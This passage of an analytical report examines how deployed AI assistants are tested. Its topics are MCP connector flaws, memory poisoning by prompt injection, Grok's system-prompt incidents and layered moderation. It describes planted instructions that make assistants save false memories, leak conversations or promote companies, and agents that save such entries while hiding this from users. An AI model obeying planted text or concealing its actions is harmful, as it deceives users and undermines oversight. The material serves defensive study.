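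A test result from May is almost certainly out of date by July, though it may still be correct. To find out, the tester has to learn what changed and whether the change affects the attack that the test covered. If the May report recorded the model's name but not the tool descriptions and scopes, the tester has nothing to compare the current ones with.

### Ordinary flaws in the tools themselves

A connector can also be unsafe from the day it appears. In October 2026, Ananto and colleagues reported 253 verified vulnerabilities affecting 343 tools on 118 MCP servers, the programs that connectors link to. One vulnerability can affect several tools.

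The researchers started with a public collection of 13,875 server records and kept projects written in Python or JavaScript that had some following among developers. Many of these would not build or run without a password or an outside service. The researchers could properly test 273 servers, which had 3,405 tools in total.

They tested these by fuzzing, in which software runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs and watches for problems. Ordinary fuzzers look mainly for crashes, but an insecure tool can open a file it shouldn't without crashing. ToFu, the researchers' system, looks for differences between a tool's description and its behavior. If the description defines an input as the name of a file in the user's workspace, ToFu checks whether the tool will open files elsewhere. A language model uses the description to choose checks from a fixed set of 74, but it does not judge the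 results. The researchers tested each tool for 60 seconds and also tested 34 servers for 24 hours each. The longer runs found 22 of the 253 vulnerabilities.

ToFu flagged 508 candidates. The researchers reproduced them by hand and read the code to learn what each server was for, so that they would not count intended behavior, such as a script runner running scripts, as a vulnerability. They rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates.

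| Kind of flaw | Verified | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool repeats unsafe text unaltered, and a browser might run it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reads or writes files outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An input can add false lines to a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The server contacts an address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool includes sensitive data in what it sends |
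| Command injection | 3 | The server runs an input as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool leaves working data on the disk |

All seven kinds are ordinary software flaws that programmers knew about long before language models. But many tools now rely on a model to send sensible inputs, and the model may be passing on inputs supplied by a web page. The total of 253 overstates the danger, because 173 are cases of reflected output or log injection, which usually do damage only if another program displays or trusts the text. The 64 cases of path traversal are more worrying, because this flaw can expose or overwrite a user's files directly.

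The 118 affected servers are 43% of those tested, but that rate does not apply to connectors in general. The test favoured open-source servers that run without an account, whereas most well-known commercial connectors need one. Only one tool on a Google Workspace server ever returned a success. A clean result is also weak evidence that a particular server is unaffected, because three identical runs each produced between 427 and 436 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three.

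On servers written in Python, ToFu could monitor a tool from inside as it opened files or made network connections. When the researchers turned this monitoring off and left only inputs and outputs, the number of candidates on those servers in one run fell by more than a third, from 169 to 107. These candidates had not been through the manual check. Someone testing a company's remote server would normally see only inputs and outputs.

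Such a tester would also have good reason to hesitate. Four servers damaged the researchers' own machine during the tests, and one of them deleted files outside its workspace. On a live service, those files might have belonged to customers.

### The Binance tool

Some tools have no outside users. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance first attributed the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop, in its *Security Incident Update* the next day. In a fuller report on 3 November, it said an AI tool had played a part in the attack.

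According to Reuters' summary of that report, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a developer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets downloaded a tool in June that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer ran malicious code as part of a fake job interview. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used one of those machines to start the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

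Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new part of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says that "none of it required a model". Segal also calls the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

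Segal's point is about the attack's novelty. The tool may have mattered more to the news coverage than to the outcome, because the attackers already had an engineer's computer and stolen credentials and might have reached the wallet developers without it. The right remedy depends on how they used the tool. If they gave it orders from the engineer's machine, they needed no prompt injection, and the fault lay in how much the tool would do for that engineer. If they planted text for it to read, the failure is closer to EchoLeak.

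No outside tester could have found this in advance. The tool had no public interface, and reaching it required breaking into an employee's computer, which probably no safe harbour would cover. An internal red team could have assumed that an attacker already controlled one laptop and asked what the company's AI tools would let that attacker do. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft.

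### What marketplaces check

*Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX Security contributed to The Hacker News, gives the harshest account of the places where people find connectors. OX studied 15,465 listings in five MCP registries and claims to have found "no guardrails and no review". It says anyone can write a server and publish it. OX sells security products, and the article does not name the registries. The claim may be fair for open registries, but it doesn't establish what Anthropic and OpenAI do in the directories for their own products. OpenAI at least labels ChatGPT's connector actions as read-only, able to write or destructive. These labels help administrators, but they don't show that the server behaves as described.

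OX's measurements are more useful than its conclusion. The listings led to 5,095 distinct host names, and 2.3% of them no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register, and the new owner would receive requests from every assistant still set up to use the old server. OX also counts the 15.6% of hosts outside the United States as a finding, although a foreign server is not in itself a flaw.

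A marketplace that did scan its listings would still have to choose a scanner. Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with several alternatives on the 273 servers in their study. ToFu flagged 118 servers, and Cisco's scanner flagged 46. Claude Sonnet 5, asked to review each tool, flagged 119, but ToFu flagged only 71 of those. The methods check for different things, so a "scanned" label would mean little unless the marketplace also said which method it used.

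### Pinning and re-approval

Pinning means accepting one version of a program and refusing later ones until someone approves them. It works well for a server that the customer runs, because the code tested in May is still the code running in June. It works less well for remote servers, which can run code very different from their public repository, according to The Hacker News article. For those servers, the customer can pin only the tools, descriptions, inputs and scopes that the connector declares. An assistant that refused to use a connector after any of these changed would have caught most of the changes in PromptArmor's table. It would not detect a new service behind Jentic's three tools, or an operator's switch to a different outside model.

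Pinning also delays repairs. A customer who pinned one of the 118 flawed servers would keep its flaws until someone approved the new version. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for everyone at once because customers did not choose which version they ran.

Asking people to approve each change still lets repairs through but takes attention. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes controls that let administrators enable or remove connectors and, in Claude, also set permissions for individual tools. An administrator reviewing every change to Datadog's connector would have had to check about seven a day.

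A narrower rule would require approval again only when a connector gains power. On PromptArmor's figures, that might cover the 196 new ChatGPT tools that OpenAI flagged as destructive, the new scopes, the new network addresses, and the connectors and tools that went from reading to writing. Together these are at most 365 events, under a tenth of the changes in the table. This seems the best compromise available, but it would miss a rewritten description, or a new tool for sending email on a connector that could already write. Automatic retesting could cover some of those cases, since software can rerun an old set of attacks without asking anyone whenever a description changes.

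A connector can also start misbehaving without declaring any change. Ananto and colleagues cite research on servers that behave well until users trust them. They also cite a proposal by Ding and colleagues for permissions that expire and that depend on attestation, which is technical proof of what software a remote server is running. Ananto and colleagues themselves recommend the more basic step of having each tool enforce the limits in its description and treat every input from a model as if a stranger had sent it. That would have prevented most of the flaws they found, whichever version a customer had approved. It would have done little to protect Binance if the attackers' requests looked like ordinary ones from an engineer with permission to make them.

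## Memory: instructions saved in one session and followed in another

An assistant's memory also changes after a test, and the user may not have intended the change. In May 2024, a month after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text in other people's documents could change it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that when a user asked about a document or image containing planted instructions, ChatGPT saved false statements about the user and relied on them in later conversations.

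Planting instructions in web pages did not work at first. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard for browsing, and checked whether it was a fixed rule that switched memory off once outside text entered the conversation. The safeguard sometimes failed, which ruled out a fixed rule. Rehberger guessed that a second model was checking the text, but could not confirm this from outside.

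OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger argued that letting untrusted text add to or erase a user's stored data is a security flaw. ChatGPT kept the false statement after the conversation ended, so OpenAI's label fits this case less well than it would fit a chatbot that repeats a false statement from a web page during a single conversation.

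Rehberger sent a more serious demonstration in June. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a saved entry that made ChatGPT's macOS app send everything the user typed and every reply in each new conversation to an outside server. Rehberger had reported this method of sending data out in April 2023, and OpenAI had blocked it in the web version that December, but the later macOS and Android apps had the same weakness. OpenAI blocked it in the macOS app in September 2024, but outside material could still write memories.

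Researchers kept finding ways for untrusted content to change saved memories. Tenable's 2025 advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, explains that ChatGPT handed browsing to a separate model with no access to the user's memories, presumably as a protection. Web content could still alter the memories, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger also planted long-term memories in Google's Gemini, despite Google's limits on what Gemini may do while it handles untrusted material.

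### What an assistant saves and what its user sees

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes memory with two formulas. A user's input *U* consists of a question and any document or page that comes with it. A writer, *W*, may add something from that input to the memory *M*:

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

In a later session the user gives a new input, *U′*. A retrieval function, *R*, picks out relevant entries, and the model, *G*, produces the answer *y* from both:

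*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

The vulnerability arises in the first formula because *U* can include text that the user supplied but did not write, such as a document. The second formula includes only the saved entry, not the document. The writer of the entry may be the model, which saves it by making a tool call, as ChatGPT does, or separate software that monitors the conversation.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT originally saved entries only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. A "Memory updated" notice then appeared, which the user could click to read the new entry. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that builds memory from past chats without any request, and in June 2026 it began to introduce a much more capable version. One reason was that saved entries went out of date, so ChatGPT might recommend restaurants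 in Singapore to someone long after their trip there had ended.

Users now have a less direct record of what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on sources including past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail when they seem likely to improve an answer. Users can read a summary of the memory, and sometimes a list of sources under an answer, but OpenAI warns that either may be incomplete. Some users can still switch back to the older list of separate entries.

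This risk comes partly from making the product more useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and recalling more helps an assistant with long tasks but also gives an attacker more openings.

### Why a fresh conversation reveals nothing

Testers often start each test in a new conversation with an empty memory, so that one test does not affect the next. This is good practice for most faults, but here it deletes the saved instruction that causes the fault. Even when the memory is kept, neither session's transcript shows both the cause and the effect. In the first session the assistant summarises a document and nothing seems wrong, and in the second it gives a slightly odd answer to an innocent question.

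Suppose a malicious document gets an entry into memory 20% of the time, a later question retrieves that entry 50% of the time, and the model then follows it 60% of the time (these figures are invented). The failure rate over both sessions is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%. A tester who clears the memory after every conversation will measure zero, however many tests they run. A tester who puts the entry into memory by hand will measure 30%, which is too high because it leaves out the 20% chance of the entry being saved.

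*MemSecBench* (2026) compared earlier research evaluations and found that most also did not test the full sequence of saving a memory entry, recalling it and acting on it. They simulated or left out a step, or tested the steps separately.

### Companies that asked assistants to remember them

On 10 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Along with the request for a summary, the buttons sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare cloud providers, with no reason to connect the comparison to the earlier click.

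Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct instructions of this kind ("over 50" in the report's introduction) from 31 companies in 14 industries. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, misreports this as more than 50 companies. All the cases involved real businesses, not criminal groups, and one sold security products. Several instructions promoted sites that give health or financial advice. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

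These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not publish how many people clicked, how many memories changed or how many links it had reviewed. It reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in Copilot. Thirty-one companies are weak evidence for Microsoft's suggestion that the technique is already widespread, though the suggestion may be right.

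A researcher without Microsoft's view of email could have measured part of this, perhaps better than Microsoft did. The buttons are on public web pages, so the researcher could search for them and would probably find companies whose links never appeared in the emails Microsoft reviewed. The researcher would have to read each instruction, since many contain only a request for a summary. Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, says that AI buttons are increasingly common and that the objections are to those that also include a request to be remembered.

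A web search cannot show whether the links reached anyone. Microsoft could see them arriving in email, and it gave its customers search queries for finding out which of their employees had clicked. But it mostly could not see whether a memory had changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic hold the memories of ChatGPT and Claude users. Microsoft had both the links and the memories only for Copilot, and it published no count of altered memories.

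### An attack followed from email to later answer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, ran the full sequence in a laboratory in July 2026. They tested personal agents, assistants that keep a memory and can act on a user's email and files. In each case, the agent checked an inbox containing ordinary messages and one malicious email. The user then asked an ordinary question in a separate session. The attack fully succeeded only if the agent saved a false entry in its memory, gave no sign of this in its visible reply, and later gave an answer that reflected the entry. The attacker could send only one email and could not see the result. Of the benchmark's 108 cases, the researchers used 52 to develop the attack and held back 56 to test it.

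Some tests ran in the background, where a timer starts the agent and the user normally sees only what the agent reports. In these tests, the attack fully succeeded in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the email check and could read the reply, the rates fell to 75% and 48.2%, respectively.

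An agent running MiniMax-M2.5, a cheaper model, saved the false entry in 98.2% of the cases where a user was present, but the attack fully succeeded in only 21.4%. The model tended to include its reasoning in the reply, where the user could see what it was doing, whereas a more polished model would have hidden the attack.

The headline figure of 87.5% is inflated by how the test cases were chosen. The researchers wrote 200 candidate cases, put each false entry directly into OpenClaw's memory, and kept the 108 in which GPT-5.4 then misbehaved. If the attack would also have failed in the other 92 cases in the full test, the rate over all 200 is about 47%. The tests also assumed that the email had already passed any spam filter. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, but the problem persists. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested five memory systems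 on 155 multi-session tasks in November and found all five susceptible, with large differences in what happened afterwards.

### Showing, sourcing and asking

Zhang and colleagues tried a defence that any user could apply. They asked the agent to list what it had checked and what it had done.

| Share of 56 cases, without → with the request | False entry saved | No sign in the reply | Full success |
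|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% → 67.9% | 82.1% → 7.1% | 75.0% → 1.8% |
| Hermes (another open-source agent), GPT-5.4 | 92.9% → 87.5% | 58.9% → 5.4% | 51.8% → 3.6% |
| Claude Code agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% → 94.6% | 80.4% → 25.0% | 71.4% → 19.6% |
| Claude Code agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% → 33.9% | 51.8% → 23.2% | 48.2% → 23.2% |

The request exposed most of the attacks, but it often did not stop the agent from saving the entry. The drop in the last column therefore protects only a user who reads the list and then deletes the entry, and in background use no user is present to make the request. Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest false entries, 19 of 56, but it gave no sign of saving 13 of them, even though the user had asked.

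Automatic defences did worse. A filter on incoming email missed 92% of the malicious messages. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside material still saved the entry in 49% of cases. A monitor missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude Code agent, even though it read the full record of the agent's actions.

Recording where each entry came from would let a user remove everything that came from one email. It would help less in Microsoft's cases, because the user clicked the button and the record might attribute the entry to the user. Rehberger had already recommended asking the user before saving in 2024, for tools that run after untrusted text has entered a conversation. Asking suits a memory made of separate entries better than one that software revises in the background, where the user might have to answer many questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend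 both measures but tested other defences.

Software can also check an entry as the assistant saves it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that these checks are much less effective against anything subtler than a direct falsehood. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a protective instruction in the agent's prompt, which substantially reduced how often the agent saved malicious instructions but gave little protection once they were in memory. The Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence advises developers to set fixed rules for the assistant's actions, such as never sending money unless the user approves the payment at the time. Such a rule limits the damage from a false memory about payments but doesn't prevent a biased recommendation, which involves no action to approve.

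Saved information is also harder to remove than it looks. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete any separate memory saved from it, and choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. OpenAI advises users who want to remove something to delete both the memory and the original chat, and to check for other copies in the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

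### One's own account and everyone else's

A tester with an ordinary account can examine much of this by playing both attacker and user, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. The tester can see whether a notice appears, read the memory page, start a new conversation, and check whether deleting the entry ends the effect. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create or update memories, and the user chooses at the start whether they draw on existing ones. A tester can therefore ask the same question many times with and without existing memories, and measure how much they alter the answers without changing them. The setting that excludes memories also turns off custom instructions and plugins, so the test account should have neither.

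The result may not apply to other accounts. A test account might hold a dozen entries, while a real user's memory may draw on years of chats, and OpenAI offers different memory features by plan and region. A planted entry could have more or less effect in a nearly empty memory than in a full one.

The tester also cannot find out how many other people have a planted entry, or whether a company that fixes such a flaw also removes the entries already saved. Volunteers could share their memory pages, but in ChatGPT the summary may omit the planted entry. OpenAI could search its own records, but it keeps logs of deleted saved memories for at most 30 days. If a user deletes a suspicious entry, as Microsoft and Rehberger both advise, OpenAI's log of it will be gone within that time.

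## System prompts: the changes to Grok in May and July 2025

A system prompt affects every user's conversations, not just one user's as a planted memory does. The company running the product can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. Grok's replies changed sharply twice in 2025, and xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot, blamed the instructions or code around the model. Anyone on Musk's social network X could tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, so many people could watch both failures as they happened.

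### Several hours in May

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with no evidence, in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. In one example from *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a user asked about a pitcher's reported pay and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The fault lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

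xAI gave its explanation on 15 May. Early the previous day, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which in the company's words, quoted by IT-Online, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever it was had got around xAI's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not disclose who had made the change or how.

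In the same week, Grok questioned how many Jews the Nazis had killed. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the prompt change had caused this too.

xAI had already blamed an employee for a similar incident in February, when users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed it once users pointed it out. They could do so because xAI did not then try to hide the prompt.

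### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "significantly" improved Grok. That weekend, xAI edited the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that by the morning of 8 July, users were already connecting a shift in Grok's answers with the edit.

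Grok went much further in its replies that day, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Members of Congress wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025) that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI switched off the replies at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time.

Three explanations followed. One of Grok's posts that evening blamed "an earlier model iteration". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday 11 July, xAI apologised and gave a more detailed account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. It said that at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had begun adding old, discarded instructions to what the model read, and that the model itself had not changed.

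One of the old lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, together these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have refused or disagreed. xAI found the lines by ablation, removing parts of the system and rerunning it to see what changed. It then deleted the old instructions, reworked the code, replayed the threads that had set off the worst replies, and added monitoring and checks before release. It also promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

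The update was live for 16 hours. In May, xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring, but by its own account it noticed the bad replies only on the morning of 8 July, and it left the bot running until that afternoon.

### What an outsider could infer on 8 July

An outside observer had the public replies, the published prompt and an ordinary account. That was more than most chatbot testers have, but it still left at least four explanations open.

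| Possible explanation | What an outsider could try | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI had retrained the model | Ask the same questions in Grok's other apps | A record of which model wrote each reply |
| Someone had changed the prompt | Compare the published prompt with older versions | The complete text the model received |
| Grok was echoing posts it had read | Ask one question in hostile and in neutral threads | The posts supplied with each request |
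| xAI wanted replies like these | Read what Musk and xAI's staff had said in public | Who approved the change, and why |

xAI held almost everything in the last column. Outsiders could read many of the threads, but not the exact selection of posts that the software passed to the model.

Testers who compared the X bot with the Grok app that day might have found some reason to doubt that retraining was the cause, since xAI later stated that the fault had affected no other service. But the app has a different prompt and reads different material, so the comparison would not have shown which part of the X bot was at fault.

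The effects of the prompt and the retrieved posts are harder to separate because, according to xAI, both were necessary. The old instructions told Grok to match the thread, and the posts in the thread were hateful. A proper test would compare Grok's replies in hostile and neutral threads, with and without the old instructions. Outsiders could not run this test because they could vary only the thread. xAI could vary both and presumably did something similar in its ablations, but it named the lines responsible without publishing the results.

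Most outsiders, including much of the press, linked the outburst to the "politically incorrect" instruction, which they could see in the published prompt. Czopek's article, published the day before xAI's explanation, did the same. xAI seems to have suspected that line at first too, since it deleted it from the published prompt on 9 July. The timing fits xAI's later account better. The published line was in place by 6 July, while the worst replies came on the 8th, hours after the code update. This is moderate evidence at best, because many of the worst replies were about a troll account's inflammatory post on the deadly floods in Texas, and that post could also explain the timing.

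It is hard to infer a cause from a symptom, as events the following week showed. Grok 4, a new model that Musk had launched on 9 July, also called itself "MechaHitler". According to an xAI statement quoted in Willison (2025), users had asked the model for its surname, and because it had none, it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier incident. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, although The Decoder found no instruction to do so in its official prompt. xAI said the model could identify its maker and tried to match the company's views.

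xAI dealt with both problems by changing the prompt, including a new line requiring "independent analysis". The remedy therefore doesn't identify the cause either. A prompt change is the quickest way to alter a chatbot's behaviour, wherever the behaviour came from.

No test of the product can show whether a change was deliberate policy, because a sentence has the same effect on a model whether a rogue employee or the company's owner wanted it there. After the May incident, the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reported widespread scepticism about xAI's repeated claims that rogue employees were responsible, given Musk's interest in South African politics. The suspicion was reasonable, but only internal messages and approval records could confirm or refute it. The July incident involved both policy and accident. xAI had openly chosen the published line. It described the return of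 the old instructions as a mistake, but somebody at the company had presumably written them on purpose originally.

### Checking a published prompt against the one in use

Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* compared xAI's July explanation with the prompt history on GitHub. The line about offending people who are politically correct had never appeared there. For 16 hours, the published prompt had omitted some of the instructions in use, and nobody reading it could have known. Willison also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

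If updates were automatic, nobody could forget to make them, but this might not fix the July fault, in which other code added text to the prompt before it reached the model. xAI also publishes its prompt as a template. The version that the AI Futures Project quotes has sections that appear only if search or memory is switched on, so two users may get different prompts from the same file.

An outsider can ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions and compare the result with the published text. A close match over several pages would be fairly good evidence that the published prompt is the one in use, since a model is unlikely to produce the same pages by chance. But Grok can search the web, so it may find the published prompt there and repeat it. A mismatch is also hard to interpret because models make things up. In May, Grok produced what looked like the rogue instruction about South Africa,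 and the AI Futures Project quoted it with a warning that it might be a hallucination.

A model's refusal to show its system prompt can be ambiguous. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, found that it would not show its prompt and sometimes stopped partway through. Willison first took this for a deliberate block, which would have contradicted xAI's earlier stance. An update to the post suggested that the app had failed to display some of the prompt's formatting. According to a second update, the text might have been regular Grok 4's prompt, which Heavy had found by searching. Willison concluded that it was "impossible to tell for sure".

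The AI Futures Project relies on the law to deter companies from publishing false prompts. Companies could lie about their prompts, as carmakers could lie about emissions, but regulators and investors punish lies more harshly than silence, and protected whistleblowers could expose the lies. This is a good safeguard against deliberate deception, but it does much less when a company doesn't know what prompt its own product is receiving, as xAI didn't on the night of 7 July. Attestation could in principle help in both cases if it covered the code that assembles the prompt as well as the prompt file.

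### Who may change a prompt

One person can edit a system prompt with a text editor, whereas altering a model's training takes weeks and many people. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) shows that xAI edited Grok's prompt repeatedly in a single week of July 2025. It deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the 9th and added a softer version on the 12th. On the 15th it removed a line giving Grok a "fantastic sense of dry humor" and added the line about independent analysis.

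The three incidents involved different failures of control. In February, an employee could change the prompt without asking anyone. By May, xAI had a review process, but someone got around it. In July, according to xAI, nobody edited the prompt file, so a rule about reviewing prompt edits might never have applied. Neumann and colleagues attribute the July incident to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for May. Stricter permissions would address the May incident, but preventing a repeat of July requires testing the finished text after every piece of software has added its part.

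xAI described such tests in its July statement. Before releasing changes, it said, it tests the model alone and then the whole bot, including its prompt and tools. The statement did not explain how the update of 7 July had passed. The members of Congress asked about this on 21 July, along with what checks xAI had added after May and whether its tests had shown any warning signs.

### Reasons for secrecy

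Most companies keep their prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues write that companies do this to prevent prompt injection, protect proprietary methods, keep safeguards consistent, and stop users from learning what the safeguards are and working around them.

The commercial reason for keeping a prompt secret is that a long one takes skill to write and a competitor could copy it in seconds. The security reasons are weaker. A prompt is a poor security boundary because the model has to read it and can therefore be led to repeat it. Neumann and colleagues describe active online communities that extract prompts and popular collections of the results, so an operator whose safeguard depends on a secret prompt should assume that someone has read it. The model may also fail to follow the prompt, as Ananto and colleagues found when a tool ran before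 the model obeyed its instruction to refuse. Secrecy might slow down a casual user, but a rule that has to hold belongs in software that the model cannot override.

Secrecy also makes a product harder to understand. Neumann and colleagues point out that people may mistake the effect of a hidden instruction for a trait of the model. With published prompts, an outsider can at least match a change in behaviour to a change in wording. According to The Decoder, the New York Times did this with Grok and found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions tested. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt had limited influence on the model.

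The AI Futures Project would let companies black out parts of a prompt, such as a list of dangerous techniques the model must never mention, if outside experts vouched for what was in them. It concedes that a company willing to take more time could get around publishing its prompts by training a bias into the model instead. It therefore wants companies to publish their model specifications too, which set out the values they train for. OpenAI and Anthropic already more or less do this.

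### Which companies publish

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight leading companies in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Neumann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most providers still kept their prompts secret.

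Neither publisher's record was complete. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs its changes. Readers can see from the log, for instance, that Anthropic first allowed some sexual or violent themes in fiction and later prohibited graphic treatments of them. The published text doesn't cover use through the programming interface or include the descriptions of Claude's tools. xAI's repository covered more products, including the bot on X and the text xAI adds for customers who use its programming interface.

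In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed that the repository of Grok's prompts was last updated on 18 November 2025. The company had already released four more numbered versions of Grok in 2026. Either the prompts had stayed the same for almost ten months or, more probably, the published ones were out of date.

Regulators may see more than the public does. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies asks signatories to include the system prompt in their report on each model. Neumann and colleagues note that some governments now require vendors to disclose prompts to show that they comply with the rules. In their survey of 109 people, an overwhelming majority wanted to know more about the prompts behind the chatbots they use.

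xAI did publish some prompts in 2026. In July, it released the code of Grok Build, its tool for programmers, after a researcher found that the tool was uploading users' entire projects to the company. The prompts are in the released files, where Willison (2026) noticed that one of them still tells the model not to reveal its contents.

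## Moderation layers: what government testers found when shown the safeguards

Companies back up the system prompt with separate software that checks requests and answers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let testers from the American and British governments examine these checks from the inside. The testers found flaws in both companies' systems, including some that an ordinary user would probably not have found.

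### The layers in order

An input filter scans the request. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. An output filter scans the answer, sometimes while the model is still generating it. Account checks look for patterns across a user's conversations, and a person may review the worst cases later.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how this works in a family of models released in July 2026. A fast classifier scans every conversation for restricted subjects, such as cybersecurity or dangerous biology. If it finds one, a slower model called the safety reasoner compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For the two larger models in the family, software also monitors their activations. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the software pauses the answer on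 the user's screen until another check decides whether to block it. Accounts that set off enough warnings go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then restrict the account, invite its owner to apply for a vetted-access programme, or ban it.

Several layers protect better than one only if they miss different things. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. The checks within the monitor, though, seem to miss many of the same examples. On a set of deliberately hard cybersecurity examples, checking the prompt caught 74.9% and checking the answer caught 79.8%. If the two checks missed examples independently, both would miss 0.251 × 0.202, or about 5%, and the monitor would catch 95%. OpenAI reports that it caught 80.6%. In biology, the same calculation gives 98.7%, and the actual figure is 94.8%. OpenAI does not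 specify whether all the figures for a subject come from the same examples. If they do, most of the cybersecurity prompts that got past one check also got past the other.

### What a blocked reply leaves open

As in the earlier example of two invented products that both failed 2% of the time, a black-box tester who receives a refusal from such a system usually cannot tell which layer caused it. A pause before the refusal could come from the activation check or from a slow connection.

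Account checks make testing harder because testing can change the system under test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra announcement, says that the model refuses more often for accounts assessed as higher-risk. Red-teaming looks a lot like misuse, so a tester's account may be assessed this way. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 forbidden requests and OpenAI reclassifies the account after the first 200. The other 2,800 results then describe the stricter behaviour and are poor evidence of what a new account would get.

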